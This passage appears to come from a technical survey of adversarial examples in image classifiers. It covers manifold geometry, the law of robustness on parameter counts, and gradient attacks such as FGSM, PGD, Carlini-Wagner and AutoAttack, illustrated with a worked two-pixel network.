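The clusters also have to satisfy

K(q + 4σ√d·ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d·ln d + 1)/10,

where q is now the largest inner product between two centres. In 3,072 dimensions no number of clusters satisfies this at σ = 1. At σ = 1/√d, with exactly perpendicular centres, it allows nine. The result is therefore evidence of a tendency in very high dimensions, and its relevance to photographs rests on analogy.

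### Codimension and the cost of covering a tube

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) explain adversarial examples mainly by the number of directions the data leave unused. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space, this number is d − k, the surface's codimension. Standard accuracy depends only on how the classifier labels points on the surface, but a robust classifier must be right everywhere within ε of the surface, a region that forms a d-dimensional tube.

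One of their artificial tasks has two classes on parallel flat squares, each 20 units wide, with a gap of 2 between them. A grid of 225 training points puts every point of one square within 1 unit of a training point, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. Covering all the space within 1 unit of that square takes far more points. In 3,072 dimensions, their formula gives a minimum of 195,000 training points if each one covers a ball of radius 1.

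This is because a ball reaches its full height only directly above its centre. At height t above the square, it covers a disc of radius √(1 − t²). With 3,070 perpendicular directions, almost all the tube's volume lies within a few times 1/3,070 of its outer surface, where the disc has a radius of only about 0.026. For data of higher dimension, the number of balls needed is impractical. It grows as (d − k)^(k/2), and 20-dimensional data need more than 7 × 10²⁶ balls per unit of volume. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this growth with the √d gap that Schmidt and colleagues proved statistically.

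The argument applies to adversarial training only if the trained model can behave arbitrarily outside the balls around its training points. Some classifiers do much better. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the class of the closest training example, so its answers extend far from the surface. On flat data like the squares, it can need at least 2^(k/2) times fewer examples, which is 1,024 times fewer when k is 20. In the experiment, adversarial training on 450 points with a budget of 1 left adversarial examples within that budget, and they were closer to the data when the codimension was higher. Training on 6,498 points helped, but the nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors with the original 450.

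On MNIST the comparison is less clear. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, attacks designed for an adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 0% but left a nearest-neighbour classifier at 78%. An attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled that classifier but not the network.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of attacks on networks trained to separate two concentric circles. Between 88% and 97% of the changes were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with a codimension of 500, a random change is also typically within about 3° of perpendicular. Also, in the plane of the circles, the perpendicular direction is the shortest route to the other class.

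### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues proposed the dimpled manifold model to explain how the boundary comes to lie so close to the images. In a simplified version, the images lie on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, with pictures of cats and of guacamole scattered across it. According to the model, training produces a boundary that lies almost flat along the sheet, dipping slightly below the cats and rising slightly above the guacamole, rather than the vertical wall a person might expect between the two kinds of picture. The boundary first moves close to the sheet in a clinging phase, which is usually fast, and then bends around individual groups of images in a slower dimpling phase.

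An attacker then needs to move the image only a short distance vertically. The change looks like noise because it does not move the image towards any picture of guacamole. The dimpled boundary also explains the drawback of adversarial training, which has to make the dimples deeper and the bends sharper. In the small region between two neighbouring images, a dimpled boundary is tilted.

Small networks trained on data along a line in two dimensions, and on a plane in three, developed boundaries of this kind. The boundary can't be drawn for CIFAR-10, so Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50 during training. The distance fell over the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated without falling further. But it was already small before training, as one would expect from the leftover random weights, so clinging to the data can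 explain only part of why the boundary is so close.

They also compared attacks confined to the data manifold with attacks confined to the directions perpendicular to it. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into k numbers and then reconstructs it. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests used two classes each. The fourth column of the table gives the length of an unrestricted attack's change divided by the length of its part along the manifold. The third column gives the ratio expected for a random change, √(d/k). The last two columns give the ℓ2 length that each restricted attack needed, relative to an unrestricted one.

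| Collection | k | Ratio for a random change | Ratio for an attack | Attack on the manifold | Attack off the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times as long | 1.03 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times as long | 1.01 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times as long | 1.02 times |

An attack that avoids the manifold directions has to go almost no farther than an unrestricted one, so the networks' weakness lies mainly outside those directions. However, these figures can be explained without dimples. If the score is roughly linear near the image, an attack confined to the manifold can use only the part of the gradient that lies along it, and has to go farther by the ratio in the fourth column. The measured distances are close to that prediction. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the ratios are also close to those of random changes, so a gradient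 spread roughly evenly over all directions would give similar results.

The approximate manifold is also crude. On CIFAR-10, an image and its reconstruction were 7.88 apart on average, while an unrestricted attack needed a change of only about 0.30. The manifold is therefore much farther from the image than the adversarial example is, yet the test still relies on the manifold having the right orientation.

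### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Unused directions cannot explain errors on the data manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) confirmed that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but also found adversarial examples on it, even where the researchers had to approximate the manifold with a generative network. Gilmer and colleagues also found errors on the manifold in their concentric spheres dataset, where the codimension is only 1.

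Adversarial errors on the data manifold seem to be closer to ordinary mistakes. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, robustness on the manifold was closely related to accuracy on new images, and training on adversarial examples from the manifold improved that accuracy. When Shamir and colleagues confined their attacks to the manifold, the changes made visual sense. One gave an aeroplane shorter wings and the colours of a bird. In Kindermans and Staats's visual task, about one in ten adversarial errors was on the manifold.

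### How many dimensions one class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (March 2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the existence of on-manifold examples calls for a broader explanation. They studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the class's perceptual manifold. For CIFAR-10, they counted an assignment as confident if its probability was above 90%. To sample the manifold, they started from random noise, with each colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and followed the gradient that raises the probability of the class until that probability passed 90%.

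They measured the spread of the samples mainly by the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²),

where the λs are the variances along the samples' principal directions. It equals d if the variances are all equal and 1 if only one of them is above zero. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class it was about 10. A different estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 filled over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, against about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave about the same figure for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

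Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class fills so much of the cube that every image is close to every class. To make this quantitative, they treat a class as a solid k-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre, and estimate its average squared distance from a random point in the cube as

(d − k)/6 + (max{0, √(k/6) − R})²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Two random points in the cube differ in each coordinate by an amount with variance 1/6, so each of the d − k directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6. The other term measures how far the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the remaining k directions. For d = 3,072, the (d − k)/6 term falls from 509 at k = 20 to 2 at k = 3,060. In simulations with semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

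A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, more than twenty times the change that fooled Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, so the model accounts for a trend but not for how small adversarial changes are. In the model, distance depends on size as much as on dimension. For example, a solid ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but the formula still gives a squared distance of 468.

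Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the participation ratio fell and the distance from random noise to the class increased as robust accuracy rose. The most robust networks had a ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of photographs. Samples from ordinary networks looked like noise. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, with ratios between 80 and 140 for those classes. Yet a network with 43.21% robust accuracy had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs and at least 1,397 for every other class. A network can evidently become fairly robust while its classes still spread over most of the available dimensions, which counts against the claim that robustness requires low dimension.

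The sampling method could produce much of the correlation by itself. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a fragile network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny gradient step, the samples are still almost pure noise and the ratio stays near 3,072. A robust network requires longer steps along gradients that depend on the class, which makes the samples more alike and lowers the ratio. Dimension and distance would then partly measure the same thing, and both describe the inputs that gradient steps from noise reach rather than all the inputs the network accepts. Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks that hide their gradients, because sampling them would have taken much more computation. Sampling failed for one class of the record-holding network by Bartoldson and colleagues.

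The 90% confidence threshold also affects the networks unequally. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, whereas ordinary networks are often more than 95% confident, so the threshold excludes many images that robust networks classify correctly.

Comparing the network's 3,060 dimensions with the photographs' 10 to 20 is also misleading, because the first figure describes every image the network accepts and the second describes only pictures that someone took. People still recognise a cat after faint noise is added in any direction, so the set of images they would call cats has 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, however few of them contribute much variance.

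Even a sound correlation would not show that lower dimension causes robustness. All but one of the 18 networks have some robustness, and training for robustness could lower the dimension as a side effect. Nobody trained any of these networks to reduce the dimension directly. A much stronger test would be to do so without using any attacked images, then measure the network's robust accuracy.

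## How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network may have too few parameters to represent a robust classifier, even when one exists for the dataset. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a lower limit on the number of parameters required, which depends on how steeply the network's score is allowed to change.

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is its steepest slope, the smallest number for which

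|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖₂

for every pair of inputs. A change of length ε can therefore move the score by at most Lε. If a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of its score, an attacker who wants to flip a score of 1 needs a change of length at least 1/L. A small L thus rules out nearby adversarial examples. A large L shows only that the function is steep somewhere, perhaps far from any real image.

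L also depends on the scale of the scores. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness* that multiplying every score by the same number changes L without changing any answer. Bubeck and Sellke's law uses labels between −1 and 1, and in its standard examples a typical input has a length of about 1. On that scale, a classifier with L near 1 and scores near ±1 withstands changes of about the same length as the image vector.

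### The law of robustness

Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and a random tenth of them are wrong. The best prediction for an input whose true class is +1 is then 0.8, and even a model that always makes the best prediction has a mean squared error of 0.36. This is the noise level, σ². A model with a clearly lower error on a large training set has fitted some of the wrong labels. If its training error is Δ below the noise level, then with high probability

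L ≥ C·(Δ/σ)·√(nd/p),

where C is a constant apart from logarithmic factors.

Fitting the data takes roughly n parameters, but with that many, L must be at least of order √d. Keeping L constant takes about nd parameters. For a dataset with the n and d of CIFAR-10, and ignoring C and Δ/σ, the lower limit on L is 55 with 50,000 parameters, 10 with 1.5 million, and 1 with 154 million. The limit also applies to a small network trained to imitate a large one, and it depends on the small network's own parameter count.

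The law has three main assumptions:

- The model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and no parameter is larger than some fixed power of n and d.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a strong form of concentration of measure. The chance that a function with slope at most L differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. The data may also be a mixture of such distributions, if there are far fewer of them than training examples.
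- The labels contain noise.

### Why smooth functions rarely fit random labels

Under isoperimetry, a smooth function's output typically varies by only about L/√d, so the function is nearly constant on high-dimensional data. The proof uses this to count functions. Suppose 50,000 inputs are drawn from a normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, for which c = 1, and a random half are labeled +1 and the rest −1.

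1. Fix one function with L = 1 before drawing the data. Its average output is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1. The chance that it reaches that more distant value at a random input is at most 2·exp(−3,072/2), or about 10⁻⁶⁶⁷.
2. To fit every label, it must reach that value at 25,000 independent inputs. The chance of this is at most about 1 in 10^16,700,000.
3. In a family of N functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large. The family therefore needs about 10^16,700,000 members before a fit becomes likely.
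4. A network with p parameters of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16p) functions, so p must be at least 3.5 million.

If L can be as large as 10, the chance in the first step rises to about 4 in 10 million, and the minimum falls to about 33,000 parameters. That is far below nd, which is 154 million here, so the constants and logarithms that "about nd" leaves out can make a large difference.

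Bubeck and Sellke's full proof also covers models that fit the labels only approximately, and models whose parameters vary continuously, which they handle by replacing the parameters with a fine grid of values. They split each label into a predictable part and noise, and show that if a model's error is Δ below the noise level, its outputs must correlate with the noise. A smooth function chosen before seeing the data is very unlikely to have outputs that do so.

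About nd parameters are also enough. Bubeck and Sellke describe a model that stores all n training inputs and their labels, n(d + 1) numbers in total, and places a smooth bump at each input, with a height that matches the label. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that the bumps do not overlap, and L stays constant. But the model does not generalize, because a new random point almost always falls outside every bump, where the output is zero.

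### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who adversarially trained MNIST networks of different sizes. Robust test accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at about 3 million. With n = 60,000 training images and d = 784 pixels, nd is 47 million. Because digits have a low intrinsic dimension, Bubeck and Sellke replaced d with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts nd at roughly 1 to 10 million. This overlaps the observed range of 200,000 to 3 million, and both ranges are above the 60,000 parameters needed for one per training example.

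For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assumed 14 million images with about 200,000 values each and guessed that the effective dimension was a couple of orders of magnitude smaller. Under their law, a smooth fit then needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, but the networks that researchers had trained robustly on ImageNet had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggested that good robust models for ImageNet might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

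Bubeck and Sellke called this comparison highly speculative. Their law concerns the training fit and the ℓ2 slope, but Madry and colleagues measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. It is also unclear what counts as label noise in a set of digits, so Bubeck and Sellke used the test error of reasonably good models, which is a couple of per cent.

The effective dimension is the weakest part of the calculation. The cited estimate for ImageNet is about 40, and multiplying that by 14 million images gives 5.6 × 10⁸ parameters, a size existing networks had already reached. The usual 1,000-class version has about an eleventh as many training images, which lowers any of these parameter counts by the same factor. The relevant dimension may be well above 40, since data packed into a small region behave in the theorem as if they had more dimensions. But because the possible parameter counts span several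 orders of magnitude, the law cannot show whether ImageNet networks are too small.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Without label noise, the general law fails, because a family with very few parameters may happen to contain a smooth function that labels everything correctly. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) studies how many parameters a ReLU network needs to fit any set of n labelled points, even the hardest, while keeping its answer constant within a given radius of each point. Let s be that radius divided by half the smallest distance between points with different labels.

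If the radius is zero, about √n parameters are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 50,000 points, that is a few hundred. Since n arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain n bits of information, each parameter has to hold about √n bits. The same number of parameters is enough as long as s is at most 1/(5n√d), which is less than one ten-millionth for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Larger radii require more parameters. For s = ½ and the same n and d, some datasets require at least 768 units in the first hidden layer, and so at least about 2.4 million parameters.

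The limit on parameter size is also necessary in general, because a single parameter of unlimited size can index a list of all possible labellings. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network that works this way, with one adjustable parameter. It can fit at least three-quarters of the random labels with a slope that depends on d but not on n.

This trick does not work for two-layer ReLU networks. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that a two-layer network with h neurons that fits random labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/h), whatever the size of its weights. Such a network has about hd parameters, so this is the same law. Shmalo (2026) proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for piecewise-linear networks, including ReLU networks, in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*. The slope of such a network jumps at its creases,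 and creases along different hyperplanes cannot cancel each other. If the slope is at most L, it cannot change by more than 2L at a crease, so a smooth network can always be rewritten with weights of limited size.

Isoperimetry is the hardest assumption to check for photographs. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to data that concentrate less tightly than isoperimetry requires. The law keeps its original form as long as p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is no more than about 61n. For much larger models, the minimum slope it guarantees falls to about n√d/p, so the theorem rules out a constant slope only when there are fewer than about n√d parameters.

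Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assume only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. The output of a smooth function can then vary by about L rather than L/√d, and the lower limit on its slope weakens to order √(n/p). A smooth fit might therefore need only about n parameters. Wu and colleagues support this by noting that networks with about 10⁶ parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, and that 10⁷ to 10⁸ are enough for ImageNet. But a lower limit cannot show that n parameters are enough. They cite a two-layer construction by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj to argue that their limit is tight, but its formula counts neurons, and each neuron has about d parameters.

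They also proved that any model that fits noisy labels, whatever its size, has a slope of at least order n^(1/d). As n grows, the points crowd together in the bounded region, and the model has to change its output over shorter distances. Wu and colleagues conclude that big data can hurt robustness, but for 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is only 1.004. Even with an effective dimension of 15, it is about 2.

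### From the training fit to robust test accuracy

L is the steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit noisy labels even though its average squared slope is exponentially small, so their law does not imply that a typical image has an adversarial example nearby.

Von Berg and colleagues proved a version for classifiers that bounds the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. If p is at least n and a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest test error any member of its family can achieve, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)). With as many parameters as training examples, the bound is of order 1/√d, or about 2% of a typical input's length in 3,072 dimensions. Their basic theorem covers finite families, such as networks whose weights have limited precision.

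They also trained networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. The average change to an image needed to alter a network's answer grew with width and then levelled off. This agrees with the direction of the law but does not test its formula. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks were also only about 50% accurate on test images.

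Size alone does not make a model robust. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) compared the sensitivity of two simplified networks at typical new inputs. They defined sensitivity as the length of the input times the length of the gradient there. In a robust model, it should stay constant as n and d grow. The first network was a random-features model, whose first layer keeps its random weights while training sets only the output weights. With common activation functions such as tanh, and with d large enough relative to n, its sensitivity grows at least as fast as n^(1/6), however many units it has. The second was a neural tangent kernel model, which approximates a wide network by treating its output as linear in the weights near their starting values. If its activation function gives the same output for a number and its negative, its sensitivity is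 of order √(nd/p), so about nd parameters are enough to keep it constant.

The law also does not apply to a model that doesn't fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and cite experiments by Rice and colleagues in which early stopping improved robustness. The law does not contradict the gains from extra training images on CIFAR-10 either, because the lower limit on L rises with n for a fixed p only if the model still fits the noise in the larger dataset.

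Bubeck and Sellke left the link between their law and robust test accuracy as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, February 2026) took a step towards solving it. Suppose the noise level is 0.36 and a model with L = 1 has a mean squared training error of 0.25. An attack of length 0.05 can raise the root-mean-square training error from 0.5 to at most 0.55, so the squared error is at most 0.3025. On new data the expected squared error is at least 0.36 even without an attack, so the gap between robust training and test error is at least 0.0575. From such gaps, More and colleagues derived a lower limit on L of order n^(1/d), the same as Wu and colleagues' limit. When they considered only functions with a small robust loss, the limit also depended on ε. Neither result involves p, so they do not determine how many parameters robust test accuracy requires.

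The number of parameters needed may be far larger than nd. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) considers two classes separated by a gap wide enough for a perfectly robust classifier to exist. A ReLU network with about nd parameters can classify all n training points robustly. But to have low robust error on new points, it may need a number of parameters exponential in d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the number is exponential in k instead. These lower bounds apply to the hardest data of each kind, and photographs may require far fewer parameters.

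## How gradients locate adversarial inputs

Concentration of measure can explain why many inputs lie close to an error. But Montanari and Wu (2022) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that it does not explain why attackers find these errors so easily. In thousands of dimensions, an error can be very close to an image and still be almost impossible to find by random search.

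### Random search

For the linear classifier with random weights from the section on tiny changes, changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by ε in the most damaging direction moves the score about 44 times as far as a typical change of ε with random signs. If half of that effect is enough to reach the boundary, random signs have to move the score by 22 standard deviations to reach it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the chance of this is at most exp(−22²/2), or about 1 in 10^105.

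If a tenth of the full effect is enough, about one random pattern in 185,000 succeeds, so an attacker could find one by repeated trials without using the gradient. But on an ImageNet image, where the gradient's advantage is 310-fold, the chance is below 1 in 10^208. The chance falls exponentially with the square of the advantage, and the advantage grows as √d, so the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d.

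Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a similar limit for noise drawn evenly from a ball around the image. If the boundary is flat and the ball's radius is K times the distance to it, one draw crosses the boundary with probability at most

½(1 − 1/K²)^(d/2).

Researchers compared random changes with those chosen by a gradient-based attack, using networks trained to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each image where it succeeded, they drew 2,000 random changes, each up to K times as long as the change the attack had found.

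| K | Limit for one draw, flat boundary, d = 3,072 | Images that any of 2,000 draws flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 10⁻¹⁹² | 0.17% |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.57% |
| 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 40.57% |

Noise five times as long as the attack rarely fooled the networks, but it did so far more often than a flat boundary would allow. The curvature of real boundaries may explain some of this excess. The attack also measured distance along only one direction, so the nearest error may have been closer than the one it found. If the nearest error was half as far away, the limit in the last row would rise to about 1%. On ImageNet, the attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 94.2% of photographs, and noise ten times as long fooled it on only 2.5% of those.

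A model can therefore pass a demanding test with random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial changes. Sutton and colleagues also described a simple problem where this follows from the geometry. Two classes fill balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart. In three dimensions the classes would overlap too much to separate well, but in 10,000 dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so a flat boundary halfway between the centres classifies at least 99.9998% of points correctly. Most points are also only about 0.05 from that boundary, and the gradient points straight at it, so an attacker who can move each point by up to 0.1 can make the classifier wrong on at least 99.9998% of them. Random changes of the same maximum length cause an error at most about 3 times in 100,000.

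### One backward pass for every pixel

A network with two pixels is enough to show how backpropagation finds the gradient. Suppose its score is

−0.3 + x₁ + 0.2x₂ − ReLU(0.94 + x₂ − 3x₁),

and it answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. If both pixels are 0.5, the ReLU receives −0.06 and outputs zero, so the score is 0.3 and the answer is "cat". This calculation is the forward pass, and it records that the ReLU is off.

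The backward pass runs from the score to the pixels, multiplying the slopes along each path. An inactive ReLU has a slope of zero, so only the direct terms contribute and the gradient is (1, 0.2). An active ReLU would add (−1) × (−3) = 3 to the first component and (−1) × 1 = −1 to the second, giving (4, −0.8).

In a large network, every pixel affects the score through the same later units. The backward pass computes each unit's effect once and uses it for all the pixels, so it finds all d rates with about as much computation as one or two forward passes. Training already computes most of this, because adjusting the first layer's weights requires computing how that layer's units affect the loss. Multiplying by those weights then gives the rates for the pixels.

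An attacker without backpropagation could estimate the gradient by raising each colour value slightly in turn and rerunning the network each time. For an image with d colour values, this takes d + 1 forward passes, or 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,529 for an ImageNet image. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, backpropagation needs about 1,000 times less computation in the first case and 50,000 times less in the second.

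### A single step

To first order, a small change δ raises the loss by g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d, so an attacker who has the gradient g can treat the loss like a linear score. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best change again moves every coordinate by ε, up where its rate is positive and down where it is negative. The altered image is

x′ = x + ε·sign(g),

and the predicted rise in loss is ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Under an ℓ2 budget the coordinates share one allowance, so the best change is proportional to the gradient itself, εg/‖g‖₂, and the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂.

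For logistic regression, the method finds the most damaging change within the budget because the loss depends only on a linear score. For deep networks, it only approximates that change, but the approximation is often good enough to cause errors. It made a convolutional maxout network misclassify 87.15% of CIFAR-10 test images with ε = 0.1 and the images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

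On the two-pixel network, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 lowers both pixels to 0.4. The approximation predicts a score of 0.18. The actual score is lower, at 0.04, because the ReLU switches on along the way, but the answer is still "cat". The attack fails even though there is an adversarial example within the budget. It moves the second pixel the wrong way, because the sign of that pixel's rate changes once the ReLU is on.

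### Repeated small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. Under an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient there, and move each coordinate by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any coordinate that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and any pixel outside the valid range back inside it. This is the projection.
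4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually between ten and a few hundred times.

The table applies this to the two-pixel network with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, starting from the original image for simplicity.

| | Pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.30 |
| After step 1 | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.20 |
| After step 2 | (0.40, 0.50) | −0.04 |
| After step 3 | (0.40, 0.55) | −0.08 |
| After step 4 | (0.40, 0.60) | −0.12 |

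The first step switches the ReLU on. After that, the attack raises the second pixel instead of lowering it, and the answer becomes "dog" at step 2. At step 3 the first pixel would fall to 0.35, but the projection returns it to 0.40. The attack ends at the corner of the budget where the score is lowest.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack for both measuring robustness and adversarial training. The paper's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Attacks with a budget of 8/255 reduced this to 56.1% with one step, 50.0% with seven and 45.8% with twenty. Networks trained only against one-step attacks with a large budget had no resistance to PGD.

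The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, so following the slope wasn't guaranteed to work. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues attacked five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 100,000 random starts per image. The runs ended at different peaks, typically about as far apart as random points in the budget. Yet for each image the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. An attacker apparently doesn't need to find the highest peak, because the peaks that PGD reaches are nearly equal in height. The experiment covered only ten images, however, and a much higher peak could still exist where gradient steps seldom lead.

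### Choosing the wrong answer

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which wrong label the model should give. The simplest method is to change the image in steps that lower the loss for that label. On ImageNet, the chosen label has to score higher than 999 others, so the gradient at the original image is a poorer guide than in an untargeted attack.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed a slower and more accurate method that looks for the shortest change instead of filling a fixed budget. It uses the logits, the scores that the network's last step converts into probabilities. Let M be the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit of the target label. The model gives the target label when M is negative. The attack minimises

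‖δ‖₂² + c·max(M(x + δ), 0).

The first term keeps the change short. The second pushes the image towards the boundary and vanishes once the image has crossed it.

The constant c sets the balance between the terms. In the two-pixel network with "dog" as the target, the score can serve as M. If c is 0.02, gradient descent from the original image stops at (0.49, 0.498), where the score is still 0.29. If c is 0.05, it continues to the boundary at about (0.413, 0.517), a change of length 0.088, which is the shortest that reaches the boundary. Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest c that succeeds and find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

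They also write each pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimise over v. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel stays between 0 and 1 without clipping. They then round the pixels to the 256 levels of an image file and adjust them if rounding has made the attack fail.

Szegedy and colleagues had used the training loss in place of M. Carlini and Wagner compared seven functions for this role and found that the average length of the change differed by up to a factor of three, with the training loss among the worst. The slope of the training loss was about half a million times smaller at the original image than at the adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to start the search was far too large near the end.

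Repeated steps made targeted attacks far more successful in Carlini and Wagner's tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. When the target was a random wrong label, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 2% of photographs, even with a free choice of ε. Repeated small sign steps succeeded on 99%. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack succeeded on every photograph, with changes of average length 0.96, or 2.22 for the hardest targets. A change of length 2.22, spread over the 268,203 colour values of a 299 × 299 image, averages about one brightness step per value.

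All these attacks rely on inputs that can change by tiny amounts. Text cannot change this way, but researchers have adapted gradient-guided search to language models.

### When an attack fails

An attack can fail on a network that still has adversarial examples. This happened with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities given by a first. The method reportedly cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks. The earlier attacks had failed because they used misleading gradients (see the next section).

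PGD can fail in less obvious ways. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* traces many overestimates of robustness to its fixed step size and to the training loss. The paper's AutoAttack tries to remove both faults and the need to tune anything by hand. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the training loss. It begins with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.
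- Auto-PGD with a loss based on the gap between the top logits, divided by another gap between logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant therefore has no effect on the attack. It tries nine target labels in turn.
- FAB, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which looks for the closest adversarial example. It can restart from random points at half the distance of the best one found so far.
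- Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 queries that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. The attacks have different weaknesses, so a defence that happens to stop one is less likely to stop them all. In tests on over 50 published models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for all but two, and it was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models.

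The loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 of these models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of PGD using the training loss. Automatic step sizes lowered it only to 54.00%, but adding the new loss lowered it to 48.53%.

With 100 iterations per run, AutoAttack needs roughly 7,800 forward passes and 1,900 backward passes for an image that survives all four of its attacks. Computing a single gradient for an ImageNet image by testing each coordinate separately would take far more passes. However, AutoAttack is a local search, so a stronger attack may succeed where it fails.

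### How far the slope is a good guide

The gradient describes only an infinitesimal change, whereas an attacker has to travel all the way to the boundary. Let f be a score whose sign decides the answer, and ∇f its gradient. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of length L straight against it would lower a positive score by L‖∇f(x)‖. The distance to the boundary would then be

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

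The estimate stays roughly correct when the gradient changes moderately. Suppose that, over the distance the attacker travels, the gradient never differs from its starting value by more than a fraction q of its starting length. Then a step of |f(x)| / ((1 − q)‖∇f(x)‖) will reach the boundary, and no step shorter than |f(x)| / ((1 + q)‖∇f(x)‖) can. If q is a half, the true distance is between two-thirds of the estimate and twice the estimate.

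In the two-pixel network, the gradient changes more than that. The estimate at the original image is 0.3/√1.04, or about 0.29, but the shortest change that reaches the boundary has length 0.088, because the slope becomes four times as steep when the ReLU switches on.

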